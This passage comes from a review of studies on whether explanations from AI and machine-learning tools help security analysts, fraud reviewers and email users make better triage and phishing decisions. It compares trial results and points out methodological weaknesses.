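The analysts made the right decision 83 per cent of the time. An analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67 per cent, because four of the six alarms were false. Analysts gave 57 explanations for correct decisions, and only 22 of these (39 per cent) named the actual cause.

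| Case | Alarm | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own vulnerability scanner | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | False | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi device resending data | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script on a computer | True | 10 | 4 |

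(The counts by case add up to 23 correct explanations, one more than the paper's total.)

Most analysts could explain the scanner case from a single entry in the equipment register. In the developers' case, eleven analysts saw that the alarm was false but only one could explain why, and some said the traffic simply felt normal. Closing an alert on that basis is risky, because traffic from an attacker who has taken over a developer's machine might feel normal too. It also leaves the next analyst with nothing to check.

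Three reviewers marked the answers strictly, rejecting those that repeated the name of the alert or said that everything was normal, and counting every explanation of a wrong decision as wrong. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have understood a case but described it badly. The right answer was also not always clear. The paper's summary of cases lists the Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but a footnote says that the machine should never have sent that traffic and calls the alarm true.

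Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while one who rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good explanations. One of the three weakest participants finished in 18 minutes, was very confident, and had not looked at details such as addresses and domains. The three strongest compared several log fields, checked them against the equipment register and searched for related events. Each person gave only six answers, so these comparisons are suggestive at best.

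Many participants complained that they lacked information, such as who owned an address or what a machine was for. Nearly all of it was in the logs or the register, but they did not find it in the roughly five minutes they had for each case. A contextual explanation that showed the machine's owner and purpose next to the alert would help with this, though the study did not test one.

### Four styles of explanation compared

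Rajhans, a software engineering manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the confidence display, written rationale, counterfactual and expandable confidence bar described earlier. The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style, and the order of the styles varied between participants. Every alert came with an AI recommendation, and participants classified the alert as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive.

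| Style | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Workload (0–100) | Trust score (0–100) | Decisions changed after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid (confidence bar that opens to a rationale) | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 77.9 | 23% |

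The hybrid and counterfactual styles were significantly more accurate than the other two, but did not differ significantly from each other. Counterfactuals took the most effort, and participants spent an average of 7.2 seconds per alert inspecting them. Written rationales were the quickest to use, but Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

With 24 people and four alerts each, the averages rest on only 96 decisions per style, so the gap between 65 and 82 per cent is about 16 alerts. Rajhans reports an F statistic of 18.42 for accuracy, which compares the variation between styles with the remaining variation. If every answer were an independent right or wrong, the averages in the table would give an F of about 3, which is only just significant. A value of 18 would mean that participants' scores were much more alike than independent answers would produce, so the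 ranking of the styles is less certain than an F of 18.42 would normally imply.

The design also cannot show whether any of the explanations helped, because participants always had an AI recommendation and an explanation. Rajhans does not report how often the AI was right. If it was right on 95 per cent of alerts, participants using the best explanation style did 13 points worse than the AI alone, and if 70 per cent, they did 12 points better. Without the AI's accuracy, readers cannot separate the two quantities in the reliance formula, the share of good advice that participants followed and the share of bad advice that they overrode.

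The software recorded each participant's first judgement before they read the explanation. Comparing accuracy before and after would have shown whether people changed their minds for the better. Rajhans describes the 23 per cent of changed decisions with the hybrid style as justified, but the study's definition counts any change, including one from right to wrong.

Rajhans uses "trust calibration" to mean a score on a trust questionnaire, not calibration in Lee and See's sense, so a higher score is better only if the tool warrants that trust.

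### Fraud analysts with and without explanations

Experiments on payment fraud include the comparison that Rajhans left out. Fraud analysts' work resembles alert triage, although they do not work in a SOC. At one large online retailer, a random forest scores every transaction for risk. The system approves transactions with low scores, declines those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to people.

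In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts reviewed 1,300 past transactions that the model was uncertain about, half of them fraudulent. At first they saw only the transaction data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, another feature-attribution method for tree-based models. Each explanation listed six features in plain language, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

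| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate orders declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 45.7 |

With the score, the analysts were a quarter faster but no more accurate than chance. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, and no explanation did better than the data alone.

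Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and the same three analysts, but made it more like their daily work. Fraud made up 15 per cent of transactions, the true rate in the uncertain band. Analysts could escalate a transaction to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. Each condition had 500 transactions, none of which the analysts had seen before.

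The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features chosen at random from the model's inputs, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. If fake explanations work as well as real ones, the benefit of the real ones does not come from their content.

The researchers judged decisions by "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. Approving a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, because the customer will probably spend another $300 over time. Wrongly declining it costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way and will usually come back. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. A missed fraud therefore costs 3.75 times as much as a wrongly declined order of the same value. The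 researchers assumed that escalation always led to the right answer but took ten minutes.

| What the analysts saw | Regret (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
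| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

This time the score made analysts faster and more accurate, but it did not significantly reduce regret. Most of the time saved probably came from fewer escalations. At ten minutes per escalation, the drop in the escalation rate from 5.9 to 2.2 per cent accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

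Explanations did not improve on showing analysts the data and score alone. Taken together, the explanations made analysts significantly slower, with no significant change in regret or accuracy. Analysts caught less fraud in every condition with an explanation, but each condition had only about 75 fraudulent transactions, too few to distinguish a moderate harm from chance.

Analysts' decisions were about as good with the fake explanations as with the real ones, although they reported less confidence with the fakes and rated the information much lower. Their confidence was also a poor guide to how much the real explanations helped. Analysts said they were sure of 36 per cent of their decisions with LIME, against 24 per cent with the score alone, but LIME had the highest regret of the seven conditions.

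In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they ignored explanations that made no sense and so worked faster, while another read and double-checked them. The analysts wanted reasons they could easily check against the rest of the transaction, and a record of how accurate similar explanations had been. The analysts in Eriksson and Grov's SOC study asked for the same kind of track record.

The conditions ran in a fixed order, with the data first and the fake explanations last, so practice may have affected the results. The researchers suspect that by the end, the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations. Both experiments used only transactions that the model was unsure about, so they do not show how explanations affect clearer cases.

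### Why realistic tasks change the answer

The score lowered accuracy in the earlier fraud experiment and raised it in the later one. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to their more realistic design, but they changed several things at once, so it is unclear from the two studies which change mattered.

The share of fraud in a sample has a large effect on accuracy even if analysts behave in the same way, and it can change which tool looks better. In the second experiment, analysts who saw the score caught 49 per cent of fraud and declined 12 per cent of legitimate orders. Their accuracy would be 82 per cent if 15 per cent of transactions were fraudulent, but 69 per cent if half were. Analysts who saw LIME caught 39 per cent of fraud and declined 8 per cent of legitimate orders. They were slightly more accurate than analysts with the score alone at the true fraud rate, but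 would have been about three points less accurate on a half-fraudulent sample.

This arithmetic does not explain why the score hurt analysts in the earlier study. If the second experiment's catch and decline rates had held on a half-fraudulent sample, analysts would still have done better with the score than with the data alone, by 69 to 65 per cent. Either the analysts in the earlier study behaved differently or the difference was chance. They may have expected the usual amount of fraud. They classified about 77 per cent of transactions as legitimate when only half were.

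Accuracy was also the wrong measure, as it is for SOC alerts. Approving every transaction in the second experiment would have been right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would have let all the fraud through. If fraudulent and legitimate orders have the same average value, approving everything would have produced a regret of about 13 per cent, worse than any condition in the table. Analysts using LIME had the best accuracy and the worst regret because they declined few legitimate orders but missed more fraud than analysts who saw only the score.

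Whether analysts can escalate an alert also affects what an experiment can measure. When analysts had to approve or decline in the first study, their doubts were counted as guesses. A Tier 1 analyst who is unsure can pass the alert on, so a useful explanation might improve the choice of what to escalate without changing any final verdict. An experiment that forces a choice between "attack" and "harmless" would miss that benefit.

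### Following the model with or without a reason

Sandia National Laboratories, which later added explanations to its own analysts' software, first tested them in an online experiment with 200 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Sage Advice?*, had each participant classify 80 emails as spam or not spam. Participants saw the sender, the subject line, whether there was a link, attachment or photo, and the model's classification, but not the email's text. The model was right 50 per cent of the time for some participants and 88 per cent for others. The explanations showed zero, three or seven features, with their SHAP importance in a table or a graph.

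In the project's full report, *SAGE Intrusion Detection System*, Smith, Acquesta and colleagues (2021) found that accuracy was 57 or 58 per cent with the weaker model and 72 to 74 per cent with the stronger one, whatever explanation people saw. Neither the number of features nor the type of display made a significant difference to accuracy. People took about four seconds per email, and slightly longer with a table of seven features than with no explanation.

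Participants agreed with the model about three-quarters of the time, whether it was right on 50 or 88 per cent of the emails. Based on the reported averages, they followed about 80 per cent of the weaker model's correct verdicts and two-thirds of its wrong ones, compared with about 78 and 60 per cent for the stronger model. Accepting every verdict from the stronger model would have raised their accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

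Scores on the trust questionnaire did not reflect the difference in accuracy between the models. They averaged 29.4 out of 40 for the model that was no better than chance and 29.2 for the one that was right 88 per cent of the time. People with low trust scores took longer to answer but followed the model about as often as people with high scores. These results are a reason to doubt that Rajhans's trust scores show appropriate trust.

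The explanations did seem to matter for one kind of mistake. When the stronger model wrongly called a spam email harmless, participants caught the error most often without an explanation, and significantly less often with three of the four explanation displays. The result rests on little data, because each participant saw only one such email per display, but it fits the theory that a persuasive explanation does the most harm when it supports a wrong "harmless" verdict.

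The participants were probably novices in security, and they could not open the email or look anything up. Their task was more like an ordinary user glancing at an inbox than an analyst working with a SIEM. The researchers also created the wrong verdicts by reversing the label and leaving the explanation unchanged, whereas a real model's explanation would fit its mistaken verdict.

### A randomised trial of an email triage agent

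Professional analysts made the same kind of mistake in a later trial. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, so the company was evaluating its own product. Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts to three groups, and each triaged 25 real emails.

The 52 analysts in the control group worked through emails in random order without AI. Another 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and could open a file with a brief reason. Their queue began with the emails that the agent had classified as malicious. The remaining 59 had their emails sorted the same way, but did not know that an agent had sorted them and saw neither verdicts nor reasons.

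The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted some. For a phishing email that impersonated Microsoft 365, for example, Bono changed the verdict to harmless and attached the reason the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one phishing email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious. Analysts who saw the verdicts knew that about 80 per cent of the "malicious" ones and 95 per cent of the "harmless" ones were correct.

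| Email and agent's verdict | What the table counts | With verdict and reason | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, correctly called malicious | Analyst called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | Analyst called it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | Analyst called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Phishing, wrongly called harmless | Analyst called it harmless | 46% | 17% |

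A "malicious" verdict did not significantly change analysts' decisions. They spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the control group, so they seem to have used these verdicts as a prompt to investigate. But a "harmless" verdict made them much more likely to judge an email harmless, whether the verdict was right or wrong. Analysts who saw this verdict missed the planted phishing email almost three times as often as analysts working alone.

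Agreement also reduced false alarms. Over the 20 emails in each queue that the agent had called harmless, an analyst with the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms and missed 0.29 more phishing emails, or about 14 false alarms avoided per extra miss. This trade was worthwhile under the trial's scoring, which gave four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one, but it would not be for a SOC that considers a missed phishing email 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio depends on how often the agent is wrong. If one in 200 "harmless" verdicts were wrong instead of one in 20, analysts would avoid about 144 false alarms per extra miss.

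Bono concludes that SOCs should let the agent close the emails it labels harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it. Analysts would then find 6.5 times as many phishing emails per minute as the control group if the agent were as accurate as it was on the collection, and about three times as many under pessimistic assumptions. But 54 per cent of the analysts who saw the wrong verdict still caught the planted email, which automatic closure would miss. A SOC could keep some of that protection by having analysts review a sample of closed emails without seeing the verdict. Analysts without AI caught 83 per cent of the planted emails, although they also flagged 35 per cent of the harmless ones.

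Based on the results of the group with the sorted queue, between 78 and 87 per cent of the gain in phishing emails found per minute came from skipping emails that the agent had called harmless, and 13 to 22 per cent came from seeing its verdicts and reasons. No group saw the verdicts without the reasons, so the trial does not show whether the reasons helped, did harm or went unread.

### What a better trial would need

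A better trial would include a group that sees only the verdict and another that sees a fake explanation, as in the second fraud experiment, to show whether the explanation's content matters. It would also need enough wrong verdicts, since those are the cases where a good explanation should change what analysts do.

Suppose a SOC wants to know whether a new explanation reduces the share of wrong "harmless" verdicts that analysts accept, from 46 per cent to 30 per cent. The standard formula for the number of wrong verdicts needed in each group is:

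n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The values are p₁ = 0.46 and p₂ = 0.30. The constants correspond to a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The result is about 140 wrong verdicts per group, compared with 56 in Bono's group with verdicts. With 12 analysts per group, each would have to judge about 12 wrong verdicts. At one wrong verdict per 100 alerts, each analyst would have to review 1,200 alerts, which would take 100 hours at five minutes per alert. The true requirement would be higher because answers from the same analyst tend to be alike.

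Researchers plant more model errors than analysts would normally meet, which may change how carefully people check. Psychologists have found that people tend to miss rare events, although Sandia's participants were better at correcting the model's false alarms when these were rare. The best compromise is probably to plant extra errors, measure separately how often analysts accept right and wrong advice, and recalculate the results for the SOC's real attack rate and costs. This recalculation is impossible if a study reports only overall accuracy on the artificial mix.

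Because analysts are in short supply, researchers also turn to substitutes. *ContextBuddy* (2025) presents a tool that picks out the most relevant context for an intrusion alert, which could help with the missing-information problem that Moosmann and colleagues found. But the paper describes a user study with non-experts and leaves tests with SOC analysts for later. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes a planned trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners, which was postponed for lack of resources and ethics approval.

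Research on malware analysis has the same problem. In *REx86* (2025), 63 undergraduates on a reverse-engineering course used one of two AI assistants to study a sample that the researchers had written. The students then rated whether the assistant had improved their understanding, but the fraud experiments showed that understanding can rise without any improvement in decisions. Students may also be easier to persuade than professionals, if Rajhans is right that novices over-trust written rationales. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) instead gives security experts realistic tasks, in which they check, write and change intrusion detection rules and judge a language model's explanations of them.

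Even a well-designed trial with real analysts usually lasts only a session or two. The fraud analysts said that in their normal work, unlike in the experiment, they regularly hear how they are performing and which transactions they got wrong. With that feedback, they might have learned which explanations to use and which to ignore.

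## Experiments with end users: phishing warnings that give reasons

Ordinary users rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who deletes a genuine email because of a wrong warning may never learn of the mistake. Users also judge each message in a few seconds, without an analyst's logs, while trying to do something else. To recreate this situation, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, told participants that they were testing a new email program, so that they would not be looking out for attacks.

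### From a detector's evidence to a warning

Filters can block emails that are almost certainly phishing and deliver those that are almost certainly harmless. *APOLLO* (2024) presents a GPT-4o tool that detects phishing emails and explains its verdicts. It describes a "grey zone" between these cases, for example a phishing probability of 60 to 95 per cent, where the user sees a warning and decides. Greco, Desolda and Esposito (2023) argue that the decision has to stay with the user, because even the best detectors misclassify some emails and blocking an important one disrupts people's work.

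A detector may use dozens of features, most of which the person reading the email would not understand. Desolda, Ardito and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*, chose seven website features that designers can explain to anyone and wrote two messages for each. Each message covers the feature, why it is dangerous, and what could happen to someone who ignores the warning. Cau and colleagues had language models write messages with the same three parts in at most 50 words.

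In *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025) automated the choice of features. Two researchers went through 1,000 phishing sites and listed 26 signs that a visitor could see, such as spelling mistakes or a request for unusual personal details. All but two of the sites had four signs or fewer, so their tool, PhishXplain, lists at most four. A small language model on the user's computer fills in the blanks in a ready-made sentence for each sign, and the tool draws boxes around the suspicious parts of a screenshot. In a month of testing, it produced explanations for 94 per cent of the 7,091 phishing sites that Google's browser protection flagged, and 96 per cent of the signs in a sample were correct.

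PhishXplain's reasons are not faithful to the detector. Google first flags a site, often because the address is on a list, and PhishXplain then looks for anything suspicious on the page. The user can still check a misspelt word or a strange address, and by Fok and Weld's argument that is enough to help with a single decision. But Saha Roy and colleagues ran the tool only on confirmed phishing sites, so their test does not show what it would write about a genuine site that Google had flagged by mistake.

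Software can also check the reasons before anyone reads them. *CyberCane* (2026) describes a phishing detector that fixes its verdict, has a language model explain it, and then compares each claim in the explanation with the stored evidence. The researchers gave the checker 30 plausible but wrong explanations, some quoting words that were not in the email. It rejected all 30 and accepted all nine faithful ones. A simpler keyword checker accepted all five explanations with invented similarity scores.

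*How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings*, a study with 18 participants, treats timing, placement and friction (how hard it is to continue) as design choices alongside the wording. Most email programs show a static banner above the message, and people often overlook it, while browsers interrupt the user with a full-page warning. Cau and colleagues used a dialog that interrupted people when they clicked the link, with a prominent button back to the email and a less prominent link to the site.

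### One email from score to warning

Suppose a customer gets an email in the name of a delivery firm, Northway Parcels, about an unpaid fee. It has a button labelled "Pay at Northway". An additive model like the one for logins might score it as follows:

| Feature of the email | Contribution | Running total | Probability at that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base score | −5.0 | −5.0 | 0.01 |
| Link goes to a site registered three days ago | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.11 |
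| Site does not belong to the firm named on the button | +2.4 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Sender has never written to this customer before | +0.9 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Sender's address passes a technical identity check | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |

A probability of 0.69 puts the email in the grey zone, so the customer gets a warning. The mismatch between the button and the site is the best reason to give, because the customer can confirm it by reading the address. They would understand the site's age as a reason but could not easily check it. An unknown sender is normal for parcel emails, so mentioning it would not help them decide.

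The identity check is the only evidence in the email's favour, so a warning that omits it explains the score less fully. But the check shows only that the email came from the domain in the sender's address, and a thief who registers a domain will pass it. Many customers would take a pass as proof that the email is genuine.

The finished warning opens after the click and before the page loads:

> **This link may lead to a fake website**
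>
> The link goes to "northway-redelivery", not to Northway Parcels' own website. Someone registered this site three days ago. Criminals often set up new sites to imitate real companies. If you enter your card details there, they could take your money.
>
> To check on a delivery, open Northway's app or type its web address yourself.
>
> **[Back to email]**  Continue to the site anyway

The second paragraph, which is not part of the three-part pattern, lets someone who is expecting a parcel pay the fee safely and does them little harm if the warning is wrong.

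A counterfactual version might read, "This link would have been considered safe if the website were several years old." This is true of the model, since removing the site's age from the score lowers the probability to 0.11. But it is bad advice, because criminals can break into old sites or buy them. One sample sentence in Cau and colleagues' instructions to the language models makes nearly the same claim about young websites.

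### Plain and explained warnings compared

Early experiments favoured giving reasons. In *Let warnings interrupt the interaction and explain*, Buono, Desolda and colleagues (2023) tested two interrupting dialogs on 300 people, one with reasons and one without. Both protected people better than existing email warnings. Cau and colleagues report the clearest comparison, from a later experiment by the same Italian research group. In that experiment, 20.8 per cent of people clicked through a generic warning, compared with 11.8 per cent for one that named a suspicious feature (p = 0.032). The reduction appeared when the warning came after the person had opened the email.

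Later experiments have had mixed results. Wagner, Ampel and colleagues (2025), in *Email Phishing Prevention*, tested a warning that included an AI explanation against a widely used warning and no warning, and found that the one with the explanation improved detection accuracy by 10.1 per cent. Schiller, Scheidt and colleagues (2026), in *Lending a Hand*, had 453 people sort emails into phishing and legitimate with the help of different support systems. None of the systems made a significant difference compared with no support, and one that used tooltips did slightly worse than the others. Whether the sender was in the contact list and whether people hovered over the links mattered more.

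In real workplaces, the presence of a warning matters far more than its detail. In the field study *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), employees who got simulated phishing emails without a warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, meaning that they went beyond clicking and did what the attacker wanted. Employees with a short warning took 998 and those with a detailed warning took 893. Either warning cut the number by about two-thirds. The number was about a tenth lower with the detailed warning than with the short one, but the researchers did not find that detailed warnings protected people better.

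Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025), in *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, ran a similar trial in which they sent a fake cafeteria voucher to 7,044 staff accounts at a German university hospital. Each version went to 587 accounts. They counted how many people entered something on the fake login page and pressed the login button.

| Version of the email | Reduction in logins | Implied login rate |
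|---|---|---|
| No warning | – | 16.5% |
| Warning page in the browser after the click | 44% | 9.2% |
| Plain-text banner | 80% | 3.3% |
| Coloured banner | 83% | 2.8% |
| Coloured banner with an explanation that the sender could not be verified | 94% | 1.0% |

The banner with an explanation did best, but it also replaced the sender's name with the words "untrustworthy sender address", so the trial cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of removing a familiar name. The difference between the two coloured banners is about 16 people versus 6. The warning page, which appeared after people had already decided to click, was the weakest of the four, although it interrupted them and highlighted the web address.

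The results of the Italian experiment and the company study may differ because the plain warning left more room for improvement in the experiment, where a fifth of people clicked through a generic dialog. Participants in a role-play have little to lose and may click out of curiosity, and a specific reason may be enough to stop them. Employees who see a bank-style alert in their real inbox may need only the alert. Neither study tested this.

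### Warnings written by language models

Writing a warning by hand for every kind of phishing email is slow, so Cau and colleagues tested whether language models could write the warnings. They divided 750 people into five groups of 150. One group saw warnings written by experts. The other four saw warnings written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B, in either a feature-based or a counterfactual style. Each person worked through 14 emails in a fictional office worker's inbox. Two were phishing, and one genuine email set off a warning by mistake.

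With feature-based reasons, 7.5 per cent of those who saw Claude's warnings on phishing links clicked through, compared with 14.6 per cent for Llama's. The difference between the two models was not quite significant (p = 0.084). Over all three warnings, the rate was 9.4 per cent for Claude and 9.9 per cent for the experts. (The experts' warnings are the ones from the earlier experiment, so this figure may reflect a different way of counting from the 11.8 per cent above.)

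The lack of a significant difference does not prove that Claude's warnings protect people as well as the experts' do, although Cau and colleagues treat it as proof. If every participant saw all three warnings and each response were independent, the true difference could lie between about four points in Claude's favour and three points in the experts' favour. People who never clicked a link saw fewer warnings, which widens the range. The data for the experts' warnings also came from the earlier experiment, so Cau and colleagues did not randomly assign people to Claude's or the experts' warnings. There was also no group with a plain warning.

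The models in the trial are now old, and current ones probably write better text. The selection process is still informative, because some of the 13 candidate models invented features. One model's text described ".com" as unusual for a company like Amazon. The researchers checked every message by hand before using it. A company that sends millions of warnings cannot do that and would need an automatic check like the one in *CyberCane*.

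### Liking, understanding and clicking less

Ratings, comprehension and behaviour do not always agree. Schiller's participants considered the support systems helpful even though the systems had no detectable effect on their decisions.

People may also click despite a warning that is easy to understand. In Cau's trial, people rated Llama's warnings as significantly easier to understand than the experts', but Llama's feature-based warnings had the highest click rate. Llama wrote short, neutral sentences, such as "You might be disclosing private information." Claude's were longer and gave a specific consequence, for example that "attackers will gain control of your Instagram account". Cau and colleagues suggest that making a warning too simple can make the danger seem smaller. This fits the results, but the difference in clicks was not significant, and the two models' texts differed in other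 ways.

Participants also reported what they thought the warning meant they should do. In each group, 71 to 78 per cent chose "do not continue", and most of the rest chose "be careful while continuing". The groups did not differ significantly. In several groups, people who understood that they should stop had much lower odds of clicking. Five people found a technical term confusing, while 109 had trouble with a general word or phrase, such as "deceptive".

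Saha Roy and colleagues showed 150 people four phishing sites, half with PhishXplain's warnings, which gave reasons, and half with Google's generic one. On a five-point scale, people rated the explained warnings 4.64 for helpfulness and the generic ones 3.09. They correctly named an average of 9.2 suspicious features with the explained warnings and 6.2 with the generic ones. But the explanations contained the answers, and people could reread them while writing, so this result is closer to a reading test than to evidence that they would have noticed the features themselves.

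The trials provide little evidence about time. Saha Roy and colleagues list evaluation time as a measure but report no result for it. PhishXplain takes about five seconds to generate a warning. They consider this acceptable because people often spend more than seven seconds reading one.

### When the warning is wrong

A wrong warning can make someone reject a genuine message. In Cau's trial, the genuine email had a link labelled "protect your account" that led to Facebook. Llama's feature-based text falsely described the address as "an imitation of the original Facebook link", and Claude's text implied much the same. Only 10 to 14 per cent of people who saw a warning on this email went on to the site.

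On this email, 10.0 per cent of people clicked through warnings with counterfactual explanations, against 14.1 per cent with feature-based reasons. The email was genuine, and according to the paper's methods section a higher click rate is better in that case, so the counterfactuals did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.288). The paper's abstract and conclusions nevertheless cite the lower rate as evidence that counterfactual explanations reduce false positives.

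Buono and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023. In their study, reasons helped people keep genuine emails that the system had flagged by mistake. Both results are possible, because people can use a reason to spot a mistake only when they can check that reason. Cau's trial did not include a warning without reasons on the genuine email, so it does not show how much the reasons added to the effect of the warning itself.

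Cau and colleagues dropped two of the models they considered, Llama 3.2 90B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experiment needed a written reason for the genuine email, and neither model would produce one with any prompt the researchers tried. In a working product, such a refusal might be a useful sign that the detector is wrong.

*Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of mistaken advice on 489 people. One group got generic advice about phishing, another got accurate advice about the specific email, and a third got specific advice with occasional errors, like those of a real system. Specific advice worked better than generic advice, but its errors reduced people's accuracy.

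Explanations could be especially harmful when they reassure users about a phishing email that the detector missed. End-user trials have barely tested this, because most tools explain only why something is dangerous. Saha Roy and colleagues propose adding signs that a site is legitimate, since their warnings did not significantly help people recognise genuine sites. In Bono's trial, however, even professional analysts missed far more phishing when an agent had called it harmless, which suggests caution about such reassurance.

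How often the detector is right probably matters more than the wording of the warning. If the figures above hold in general, giving reasons prevents 9 clicks per 100 warnings on phishing emails, and people turn away from 88 per cent of genuine messages that carry a warning.

| Share of warnings that are right | Extra phishing clicks prevented by reasons, per 100 warnings | Genuine messages lost, per 100 warnings |
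|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.1 | 9 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 44 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 79 |

An earlier experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, summarised in the review *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), supports this. It varied four features of a warning system that relied on reports from other users. The system's accuracy rate had the most influence. A higher rate helped people catch more phishing, reject fewer genuine emails and feel less anxious.

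### Habituation

People pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times, an effect called habituation. In Cau's trial, each extra point of familiarity with the warning, on a five-point scale, went with 2.20 times the odds of clicking through. For someone with a 10 per cent chance of clicking, that would mean about 20 per cent. This is a correlation from a single session, so it could also mean that people who ignore warnings feel they already know them.

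The usual remedy is a polymorphic warning, which changes its appearance each time. Explained warnings already vary in part, because the reason changes with the email, but the heading, layout and three-part pattern stay the same. None of these trials showed people explained warnings for weeks to test whether the reasons kept their effect. The hospital trial is somewhat encouraging, because the hospital already used the plain-text banner and it still cut logins by 80 per cent, though staff may have seen it only rarely.

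### Whether reading reasons teaches people

Explanations could help even when the detector misses an attack, if they teach people what to look for. After the four warnings, Saha Roy's participants judged eight new sites, four of them phishing, without warnings. The group that had read explanations identified 87 per cent of the phishing sites, compared with 60 per cent for the group that had seen the generic warning. On the genuine sites, the explanation group was right 74 per cent of the time and the generic-warning group 65 per cent, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.055). The explanation group seems to have learned something, because becoming more suspicious of everything would have made it worse on the genuine sites.

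People who knew least about security gained most. Their average rose from 5.0 correct out of eight sites to 6.8, while experienced people did about equally well in both groups. But only 29 participants were in the least knowledgeable category.

The conditions favored learning. The researchers chose new phishing sites with the same kinds of signs that the explanations had pointed out, tested people immediately, and had them write down why each warned site was suspicious. Ordinary users do not write down reasons when a warning interrupts them, and they may learn less without doing so, because the explained warning in Wagner's experiment reduced germane cognitive load, the mental effort that goes into building lasting understanding. Users may remember less when a warning makes the decision easier.

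Longer-term evidence comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies through a year of simulated phishing, immediate feedback after mistakes and mandatory training. The success rate of the simulated attacks nearly halved within six months and then levelled off. Any part of the programme could have caused the improvement. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) argues that people click more from inattention than from lack of education, and proposes small tasks that make them read a link before opening it. If so, teaching people the signs of phishing will help only when they stop to look.

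### Role-play inboxes and real ones

Most of the trials that compared reasons with plain warnings took place online, with paid volunteers who had nothing of their own at risk. Cau's participants were 33 years old on average, and the researchers acknowledge that older adults and people with few digital skills were probably missing. The instructions also invited participants to try the links in the emails, so clicking was part of the task. *PiMRef* (2025) tested a detector's explanations on 20 volunteers, all with a background in computing, though its genuine emails were a difficult set of real security notices whose urgent tone resembles phishing.

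Attacks were also far more common in these experiments than in real use. Phishing made up 14 per cent of the emails in Cau's trial and half of the sites in Saha Roy's test. Tolsdorf and colleagues cite a British hospital trust whose security systems flagged 2 to 3 per cent of incoming email and web traffic as suspicious, only some of which would have been phishing. As in the analyst trials, the unrealistic share of attacks may change how carefully people check.

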